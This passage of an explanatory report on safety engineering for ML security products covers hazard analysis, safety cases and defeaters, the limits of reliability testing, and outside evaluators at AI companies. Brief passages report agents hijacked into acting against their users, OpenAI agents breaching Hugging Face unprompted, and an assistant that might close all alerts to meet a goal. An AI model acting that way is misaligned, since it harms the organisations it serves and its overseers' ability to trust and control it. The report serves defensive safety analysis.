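The overlap allows a rough estimate of what both methods missed. FMEA found 13 of STPA's 22 hazards, or 59%. If it also found 59% of all hazards, the total is:

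21 / (13/22) = 21 × 22 / 13 ≈ 36

Sulaman and colleagues counted 30 distinct hazards, so about six would have escaped both methods. The number missed is probably higher, because both methods tend to miss the same less obvious hazards. Each method found hazards that the other missed, so it makes sense for a vendor to use both, with FMEA for the training pipeline and STPA for the product as a whole.

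### Can ordinary developers do it?

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, argue that developers of any product with machine learning should analyse hazards, and that language models can make this affordable. They tried this on an app that recommends hiking trails. With a language model's help, they listed 20 groups of people the app affects, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. The model could go through all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2. The app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas, a hazard they would not have expected.

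Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards. They found that the analysis can quickly become unmanageable, and they warn that developers without safety training may do it superficially. Their example shows that a language model can list many hazards with little effort. Because they did not test the process with such developers, it does not show that an ordinary team would choose the right ones.

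Other experience suggests that choosing well is the difficult part. Google found it very hard to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop, because participants struggled to choose the right level of detail. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project in which even a talented and experienced team applied STPA to an important information system for several years without getting the expected results. The auditors measured the work against SAE J3307, a 2025 standard that sets out the steps and deliverables of an STPA. Carlucci and colleagues add that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards in the same system.

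A small analysis can still be useful. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) reports on three people who met for about an hour a week over four months, or about 50 person-hours. They considered their analysis accurate but not exhaustive. A security vendor with that much time could start with the command that could do the most damage, such as removing a file from every machine, and have two people analyse it independently. If either finds a hazard the other missed, that suggests the search should continue.

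## Safety cases and the limits of statistical evidence

Hazard analysis gives a vendor a list of requirements. Tests, proofs and reviews show how far the product meets them, but someone still has to decide whether the results justify a release. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case is commonly defined as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*). A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the product will not remove hospital software". Evidence is something people can inspect, such as a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

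The argument is often the weakest part of a safety case. Suppose a detector flagged none of 300,000 harmless programs in a test. This result supports a claim about false alarms in hospitals only if the test programs resemble the ones hospitals run.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a report that the product removed a hospital's medication software. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, such as the discovery that the test included no hospital software.

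### AMLAS in six stages

Hawkins and colleagues, at the University of York, developed a method called AMLAS for building the safety case of a learned component while developing the component itself. Their examples come mostly from cars and medicine, but the six stages also fit a detector:

1. Scoping. Developers decide which of the whole product's safety requirements the learned component must help to meet. These requirements don't yet mention a model or an error rate. If another part of the product provides a safeguard, the component can have a weaker requirement.
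2. Requirements. Developers turn the result into something they can measure. They always need requirements for performance, such as a maximum false-positive rate, and for robustness, such as keeping to that rate on programs built with unfamiliar tools. Experts or simulations then check that a component meeting these requirements would be safe in the product.
3. Data management. Developers specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. They collect separate data for development, internal testing and verification, and log their decisions.
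4. Model learning. Developers train several candidate models, compare them on the internal test data and choose one. They record why they chose its type, settings and threshold.
5. Verification. Other people test the chosen model on the verification data, which they have collected to make it fail. They can also use formal proofs, but must explain what the proved property means in practice.
6. Deployment. Developers put the model into the product and test the two together in realistic scenarios. They predict which wrong inputs and outputs will occur, and show that the product stays acceptably safe when they do.

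Each stage produces part of the argument, with references to its evidence. A failure in one stage can send developers back to an earlier one.

The developers must not see the verification data, because they could then train the model to handle those particular files without fixing the general weakness. Label accuracy also matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote. This is another reason to have analysts resolve disputed antivirus labels.

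AMLAS applies again whenever a vendor updates the component. A vendor that retrains every week can't rewrite the safety case each time, but it can keep the argument and have its release system regenerate the evidence. If the new evidence no longer supports a claim in the argument, the system should stop the release.

The method takes the product's safety requirements as given, so a hazard that the earlier analysis missed will also be missing from the safety case. It also focuses on models trained from labelled examples before release. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that existing work of this kind gives little guidance on language-model features, which can follow hidden instructions or change behaviour when the provider updates the model. Vendors of security assistants therefore have less guidance than vendors of detectors.

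### A safety case for critical system files

Suppose a vendor claims that its endpoint product will not disable any file that Windows needs to start, and supports this with three smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The protected list contains every file that Windows needs to start | Files collected from a clean installation of each supported version |
| 2. The service that removes files refuses to remove a listed one | A proof about the service's code, and a test that orders the removal of every listed file |
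| 3. No other part of the product can disable a file | A review of which processes have permission to remove files |

If all three claims are true, the main claim is true regardless of the detector's verdict, so the computer would still start even if the detector flagged every file in Windows.

An undercutting defeater threatens claim 1. The list identifies files by their fingerprints, and Windows updates replace some of those files every month. The clean installations therefore provide no evidence about next month's versions, which the detector may also be more likely to misjudge because they are new. To repair the case, the vendor changes the service to protect any file with a valid signature that Microsoft uses for parts of Windows. The new evidence is a test on preview versions of each update. Attackers sometimes misuse genuine Windows tools, but the product can still stop the running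 program without removing the file.

A tester then finds a rebutting defeater for claim 3 by disconnecting a computer from the network and restarting it. The product's driver holds an unfamiliar system file until the cloud models return a verdict, which never arrives, and Windows doesn't start. The file is still on the disk, but the product has disabled it. The review missed this because it covered only permission to remove files. The vendor changes the driver so that it applies the same protection rule before it blocks anything, and adds an offline restart to the tests for every release.

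The repaired case still has a gap. A virus that infects a system file invalidates the file's signature, so the product may quarantine it and stop Windows from starting. The vendor can narrow the claim to unmodified files, or make the product replace an infected file with a clean copy.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns the most capable AI models, describes the same procedure. The team either refutes a defeater with evidence or, if the defeater holds, changes the argument or the system. The safety case is incomplete until the team has dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

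*Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a form for recording each defeater, the claims it affects and its source. Reviewers can tell from the source whether somebody observed the problem, as in the restart test, or only thought of it. One defeater can affect several claims. Here, the Windows updates also weaken the evidence for claim 2, because the removal test covered only files already on the list.

### Why testing alone is not enough

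A vendor that relies on testing instead of a safety argument has to show that the product's failure rate is very low. A million computers that are always on run for a total of almost nine billion hours a year. If the product disables a critical file once in a million hours, this will happen about 8,800 times a year. Even at one failure in a billion hours, it will happen about nine times a year.

One failure in a billion hours is also a common limit on catastrophic failures in airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider it reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But by the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

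Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by treating probability as a degree of belief. Suppose an observer has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. For a 95% chance, the test must last 19 times as long as the period it is meant to predict. An observer with good reasons to trust the program can test for less time, but those reasons then need evidence too. An observer who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that the program has an even chance of running for a million more must essentially have believed that before the test.

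Rare failures can take too long to observe even when many copies of a system run at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. At that failure rate, the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to appear.

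Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and the rest take ever longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the hours of operation before it are weaker evidence of reliability, especially if the fix is to retrain a detector.

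Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. Detectors seem to qualify, but the limit on testing them is the supply of suitable files rather than computing time. If each computer runs five new programs a day, three billion hours of use involve about 625 million programs. At a tenth of a second per program, 24 computers could score them all in a month. But the vendor would need 625 million different harmless programs with reliable labels, and the test set of Joyce and colleagues had 303,000.

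### What a million machines can show

A million machines accumulate three billion hours in 125 days, so a large vendor could collect the required evidence through normal use, but only under several assumptions.

Statistical evidence from operation applies only while the product stays the same. If the vendor releases a new model every week, each model accumulates only 168 million hours of operation across all installations. If no failures occur in that time, the evidence supports a claim of at most one failure in 56 million hours.

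The failures must also be independent. If the main danger is a Windows update whose files the detector flags, a million machines that receive the same update count as one trial. Monthly updates therefore provide about four trials in 125 days. For *n* successes in *n* trials, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of another success as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), again assuming no prior opinion. After four harmless updates, that is only 5/6. This figure is too pessimistic for a vendor that tests each update in advance, but the evidence is still much weaker than three billion hours suggests.

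The vendor must also learn of every failure, including those on computers that can't start. The failure rate must remain constant, and customers must use their computers next year much as they did this year.

Even if all this is true, the evidence is available only after a million customers have taken the risk. Collecting part of it in shadow mode avoids some of that risk.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that combining tests with other evidence, such as a good record on earlier products, helps only a little. They suggest designing the larger system so that no program needs a very low failure rate. British nuclear guidelines at the time took this approach and never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

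The protected list does the same for a detector. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1 critical file in 100,000, and the protection fails in 1 case in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, the product disables a critical file in one case in a billion. Separate tests could support the two figures, with about 300,000 cases for the detector and 30,000 for the protection. But in the original design the failures weren't independent, because a Windows update could add files that were both unfamiliar to the detector and missing from the list. Protecting files by signature removes this common cause, which further tests of either part would not have done.

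### When an attacker chooses the inputs

These calculations also assume that tomorrow's inputs resemble the test inputs. Let *q*(*x*) be the share of inputs of kind *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the product fails on them and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate per input is:

*p* = Σ *q*(*x*) × *f*(*x*), summed over all kinds of input

A test estimates *p* for the mixture of inputs it uses. Drift usually changes *q* gradually, but an attacker who finds one kind of input on which the product fails can raise the share of such inputs from one in a trillion to nearly 100% in a day, and *p* rises with it. The predictable detector described earlier is an example. Testing the old mixture for longer doesn't protect against this, because it shows only that such inputs were rare.

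A proof that *f*(*x*) is 0 for a whole class of inputs, such as the proof that the service never removes a listed file, doesn't depend on how common those inputs are. Statistics are also useful for inputs that attackers can't choose. Attackers don't decide which files Microsoft ships with Windows, so the false-positive rate measured on those files is a better guide to future performance than the detection rate measured on malware. Attackers might still poison the training data to make the detector flag such a file.

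A product can also check while it runs whether its inputs still resemble the ones it was designed for. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review methods for this and distinguish three reasons why a model may be unreliable on an input. For a detector, they might look like this:

| Reason | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
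| The input is outside the conditions that the safety case covers | A program for an unsupported version of Windows | Raise an alert but take no automatic action |
| The conditions are covered, but the training data are too sparse | A program in a rare programming language | Collect more examples |
| The data are adequate, but the model failed to learn from them | A common type of installer that the model misjudges | Change the model or its training |

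In a safety case, developers can use out-of-distribution detection before release as one of the criteria for accepting the software. After release, it can warn them that an assumption in the safety case no longer holds.

However, the monitor also needs evidence that it works. In the Android tests by Herzog and colleagues, most errors were outside the least confident verdicts. An attacker can also make malware look ordinary, as in the Cylance bypass. A monitor is therefore better evidence that a vendor will notice changes in ordinary software than that it will notice an attack.

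### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

A safety case can look convincing and still be wrong. One finished in 2005 concluded that the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, was safe. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the manufacturers wrote the safety case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. They left 40% of the risks open or without proper safeguards, including the one that caused the accident. The review found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years (quoted in *Normalisation of deviance*, London Review of Books). This informal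 statistical argument was poor because the aircraft was ageing and flying more demanding missions than before.

Such an assumption encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, made this a central criticism of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People asked to write such an argument have little reason to look for evidence against it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo the problems Haddon-Cave found.

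Some defenders of safety cases acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) consider it credible, although they reject the criticism that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, citing research showing that the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to avoid.

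It is less clear that safety cases are worse than the alternatives. Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Drilling at sea is dangerous under any system of regulation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety cases. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, says that companies present the same evidence for the same equipment in aviation certification and in safety-case proceedings, and reports seeing no systematic bias. This is one engineer's impression, but companies want their products to pass under either system.

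Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable". He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and giving operators and maintainers a major part in writing them. A security vendor could follow this advice by involving some customers' administrators and the support staff who handle false positives.

### Searching for defeaters

Independent reviewers are the usual remedy for confirmation bias. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) says that good reviewers help, but that they typically take part only occasionally and mostly near the end. By then, a serious objection may require an expensive redesign. The paper therefore recommends looking for defeaters at every step and writing a countercase, which argues that the main claim is false.

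For the endpoint product, the countercase would be an argument that the product will stop Windows from working. It might start with the DigiCert incident. Root certificates aren't files that Windows needs in order to start, so the product could cause the same harm even if the vendor's claim were true. The vendor would have to extend the claim and the protection to certificates and important settings.

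The search for defeaters can be superficial. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, it suffers from confirmation bias and from differences in reviewers' expertise. The paper's classification of defeaters from published work can serve as a starting list. *CoDefeater* (2024) used two case studies to explore whether language models could find defeaters. Today's models are far more capable, but an engineer still has to decide which objections are real.

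It is unclear how much confidence even a thorough search for defeaters justifies. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that experts disagree about what a resolved defeater implies. A long list of refuted objections is weak evidence if the objections were easy to refute. Having two reviewers search separately gives a better indication. If each finds ten defeaters and only two appear on both lists, the overlap method used earlier for hazards estimates 10 × 10 / 2 = 50 defeaters in total. Together the reviewers have found 18, so the vendor should keep looking before it relies on the case.

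## Which safety-critical practices carry over to learned components

Safety cases, hazard analysis and limits on failure rates come from industries where faulty equipment can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and notes that a growing body of work recommends such methods to developers of the most capable AI models. Aviation is a popular example, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes its software standard, DO-178C, as a model for AI because it requires thorough documentation and third-party validation.

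The argument for copying these industries is simple. Makers of aircraft, trains and cars have made dangerous software acceptably safe through written requirements, hazard analysis and independent checks. AI can also do serious harm, so its developers should adopt the same practices. This conclusion holds only if the practices would work on AI, which depends on five premises:

1. Developers can specify the intended behaviour.
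2. They can bound the environment in which the system operates.
3. No opponent chooses the failures.
4. Changes are rare enough for someone to reassess the system after each one.
5. Someone independent checks the work and can stop a release.

Aviation sets a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but nobody can test software to that limit, and DO-178C, the aviation software standard, doesn't ask developers to. The standard grades software by the harm a failure could do and requires more checks for the higher grades. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) overstates the case by taking the limit as proof that verifiable numerical thresholds are possible for highly complex systems. AI developers can copy the standard's process, but it won't give them a measured failure rate.

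### Can developers specify the behaviour?

Engineers write down what a conventional component must do. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US report mainly about physical systems such as self-driving cars, explains that a learned component has a set of training examples in place of that written specification. The examples can't cover every possible input, so safety depends on the component treating similar inputs similarly. This is a problem for malware detection, because a backup program and ransomware can have similar features but need opposite verdicts.

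The National Academies suggest a catalogue of scenarios, each with its own accuracy target. Suppose a vendor promises at most 1 wrongful quarantine per 100,000 harmless programs, and 1% of those programs are hospital software. The vendor could keep its promise even if the detector wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 hospital programs, as long as it flagged only 1 in 200,000 of the others. A separate target for hospital software would expose the higher error rate.

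Designers can then plot accuracy against the amount of training data to estimate how many examples each scenario needs. If each doubling of the hospital data cut errors by a fifth, halving the errors would take almost nine times as much data, and a safeguard elsewhere in the product might be cheaper.

A detector's verdicts will never have a complete specification, because no catalogue can include every kind of program, but the product's actions can have one. For example, the rule "Never remove a file on the protected list" is as precise as most requirements in aviation, and ordinary code can enforce it.

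Tracing behaviour to requirements carries over less well to language models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that they can acquire capabilities that no specification called for, so developers can't trace every safety-relevant behaviour back to a requirement. Vague goals are also a problem, because a security assistant told to reduce the number of open alerts could do so by closing them all.

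An assistant's permissions, like a detector's, are easy to specify when they are rules such as "never send email outside the company", but a requirement such as "give sound advice" is much harder to specify. Security assistants also need requirements for when to stop, defer or hand over to a person, and *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, identifies specifying these as a recurring gap.

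### Can they bound the environment?

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for. One example from the National Academies is a driver-assistance system for freeways in daylight and good weather. The system has to recognise when it has left this domain. If it relies on a learned component to recognise fog, that check will make mistakes too.

An endpoint product can check some conditions exactly, such as the version of Windows. But the files it classifies come from what the National Academies call an open world, where a system keeps encountering new things even inside its domain. Developers of such systems need a way to detect new kinds of input and a routine for collecting new data and retraining.

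A model learns to represent only the features that its training task required, so a novelty detector may miss a new kind of malware that differs in some other way. Developers can test the detector on examples withheld from training, but they can't check before release whether future novelties will resemble those examples.

For general-purpose models, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes defining an operational design domain for each use, because most assessments examine a model's general properties and ignore where people will use it. By contrast, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls safe general-purpose AI an "oxymoron" and suggests that many safety-critical settings need simpler models that engineers can analyse.

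This is good advice wherever a simpler model can do the job. A company can also give a general-purpose model a narrow job. An assistant limited to summarising alerts can take few actions, even though it may read any text. It seems more useful to limit the actions such a model can take than the text it can read. The company then has to assess the whole product, because the instructions and tools around a model can change its behaviour considerably.

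### What if an opponent chooses the failures?

Attackers adapt to detectors, unlike bad weather, which doesn't adapt to an aircraft's design. The premise that hazards don't adapt to a system's design is therefore false for security products and for any language model that reads text from outsiders.

The National Academies found no technical fix for adversarial attacks. On a standard test of image classifiers, accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70%. Mathematical proofs of robustness covered only narrow kinds of attack, and the networks that researchers could verify were orders of magnitude smaller than those in use.

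Ordinary machine-learning teams may also give attacks too little weight. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) asked 30 practitioners to pick their five main problems with models in production. Nineteen chose silent failures, in which a model gives a wrong answer without warning, and 17 chose data unlike the training data. Only nine chose attacks. The participants were a convenience sample, and many worked on health, education or finance applications. Security vendors would probably answer differently, but they should still be careful about borrowing a checklist from another field.

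Safety-critical industries face saboteurs too. Carmakers, for example, have a separate standard for cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434. But an attacker usually has to break into a car's systems before sending them harmful commands, while a detector has to accept attackers' files as part of its normal work. Its vendor therefore has to assume hostile input in every analysis.

For agents, *Beyond Component Testing* also treats accidents and attacks together. Of the 61 safety papers it reviewed, 23 were about accidental failures, 29 about attacks and only nine about both. Yet a hijacked command can cause a physical accident, and a safe-stop procedure also has to work during an attack.

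Practices that rely on past failure rates carry over poorly to learned components, but limits that ordinary code enforces still work well, because they hold no matter how often an attacker tries to break them.

### Should agents defend critical systems?

Researchers at the AI Now Institute made code-checking agents from Anthropic and OpenAI act against their users. Because of the problem of hostile input, the institute considers such agents unfit for safety-critical and national security uses, and questions whether they can ever be fit.

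The case for using agents anyway is that attackers already use them. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's model Claude for most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Agents can also attack without being told to. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Defenders who search for flaws by hand may find them later than attackers who use AI.

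This argument supports using AI to find flaws, but it doesn't show that a defender's agent needs broad permissions. A defender also risks more than an attacker if its agent is fooled, because it may lose control of the system it was protecting, while the attacker may lose only one attempt. Running the defender's agent in isolation, as described earlier, keeps most of the benefit of using AI to find flaws.

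AI Now would reject some of these arrangements, because it also advises against agents that read untrusted data and then inform security decisions. Taken literally, that advice would rule out most security assistants. Conventional detectors also use untrusted data to inform security decisions, and attackers can fool them too. They are easier to contain mainly because they can only return a score, whereas an agent may be able to run commands. AI Now's evidence is strong for agents that can run commands, but weaker for assistants that can only report findings.

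### Are changes rare enough to reassess?

According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, the safety argument in traditional engineering largely stabilises once a system passes its assessment, and lasts until the next design change or certification cycle. A detector that its vendor retrains every week never reaches that point. If an assessment took four weeks, the assessed version would be about four versions out of date by the time it passed.

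Retraining less often would create another danger. The National Academies treat continual retraining as a requirement for safety in an open world, so the need for stable evidence conflicts with the need to keep the model current. The usual compromise is for the vendor to thoroughly assess the code that enforces limits and change it rarely, while automated tests check each new model. This works only if the safety argument for that code holds for any model, including a bad one.

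Language models are harder to freeze because a customer may change the instructions and tools, and the provider may replace the model. The National Academies warn that small changes to data, settings or surroundings can have very large effects on a system's behaviour. In the survey by Abdelkader and colleagues, 19 of the 30 practitioners named model versioning as a challenge. A company can at least insist on a fixed model version and repeat its tests before switching to another.

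*Catastrophic Liability* also argues that advanced AI, unlike an aircraft that exists only on paper, can pose risks while developers are still building it. A company may use an AI agent internally for months before release, so a check at release would come too late to prevent harm from that use.

### Who checks the work, and can they stop it?

Aviation requires independent checks at two levels. Within the company, DO-178C requires someone other than the developer to carry out many of the checks on the most critical software, and a public authority must then certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. This arrangement has sometimes failed. US regulators had delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. But regulators still had the power to ground every aircraft of that type, and they used it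 after the crashes.

A security vendor can adopt the independent checks that safety-critical developers use within their own organizations. The National Academies and AMLAS both recommend a separate verification team with its own data. The National Academies also suggest having several teams write requirements independently, since agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are valid. Security vendors face weaker outside pressure. Microsoft sets conditions for antivirus vendors on Windows, but it also sells a competing product.

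The largest AI companies let in outside assessors in autumn 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights, and those in the lowest of three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

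Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company called the parallel imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority, while Anthropic chose METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), published a month before the terms came out, SE Gyges objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The announced terms don't answer this objection.

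Funding is another problem for independent evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better.

METR had already shown some independence in a separate project by disagreeing publicly with Anthropic, which is better evidence than a promise in a contract. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

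Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would help other companies speed up and so increase the risk.

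On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo will examine four claims, much as a reviewer examines the claims in a safety case. One is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

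Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

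| | Airliner software | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The law names the authority | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | What the authority needs to judge compliance | Close to that of internal risk staff, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, data and records; approved staff |
| Publication | Most technical evidence stays confidential | No veto, but narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions |
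| Power to stop a release | Yes | None announced | None announced |

The AI assessors usually have more freedom to publish than aviation inspectors, but their only sanction is publicity. They may also lack time. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also warns of a possible shortage of qualified auditors, but cites the growth of product-testing laboratories as evidence that enough demand can produce more auditors.

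### What standards and law require

For cars, the closest standard is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for an AI component from those of the vehicle, manage the training data, verify the component, argue that it is safe and monitor it in use. These steps resemble those of AMLAS. Companies adopt the standard voluntarily, and it places no obligation on security vendors.

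The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software sold in the EU, including antivirus programs. Manufacturers must assess their products' cybersecurity risks, ship them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates. They must also limit the harm their products do to other devices and networks. Most of these duties apply from December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products.

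The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Under this definition, a reliable bypass like the one in Cylance's product would probably count as a vulnerability, while an isolated false negative would not.

The Act also provides for some outside checks. Makers of antivirus software may assess their own products if they fully apply the relevant European standards, but intrusion detection systems need an outside assessment. Authorities can order an unsafe product off the market. A product needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification, and a security update that doesn't change the product's purpose usually doesn't count as one. Weekly retraining therefore probably wouldn't require a new assessment, so the vendor's own tests remain the main protection against a bad model.

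The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for products on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. As adopted in 2024, it defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people or property. Under recital 55, however, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components, which seems to exclude a security detector even if it could disable a water company's control software.

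Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create rules of their own. Because of the word "solely", a detector that also shuts down pumps when it detects dangerous pressure could still be high-risk, since it has a second purpose. For ordinary detectors, the exclusion does not account for the harm that a false positive can do to the protected system. The infrastructure duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

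The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately. Providers of the most capable ones must test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but a model, unlike an airliner, doesn't need an authority's approval before release.

### Which practices carry over

| Practice | Condition it needs | Detectors | Language models |
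|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Developers can specify the behaviour | Met for actions, not for verdicts | Met for permissions, hardly for answers |
| Operational design domain | The product can tell when it is outside the domain | Met for the platform, not for new kinds of file | Partly met if the product limits tasks and tools |
| Failure rates from testing | Future inputs resemble the test inputs | Roughly met for harmless files, not for malware | Not met when outsiders write the input |
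| Hazard analysis | Analysts can list the possible actions and their effects | Met | Met with a few fixed tools, not with arbitrary commands |
| Limits enforced in ordinary code | Every action passes through that code | Met if the vendor designs the product this way | Met if the model runs in isolation with few permissions |
| Reassessment after every change | Assessment is faster than change | Met only by automated tests | Met only while the customer can fix the model version and settings |
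| Independent verification | Separate people have their own data and enough access | Within the vendor's power | Partly met at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Outside approval before release | An authority can refuse it | Partly met in the EU from December 2027 | Not met |
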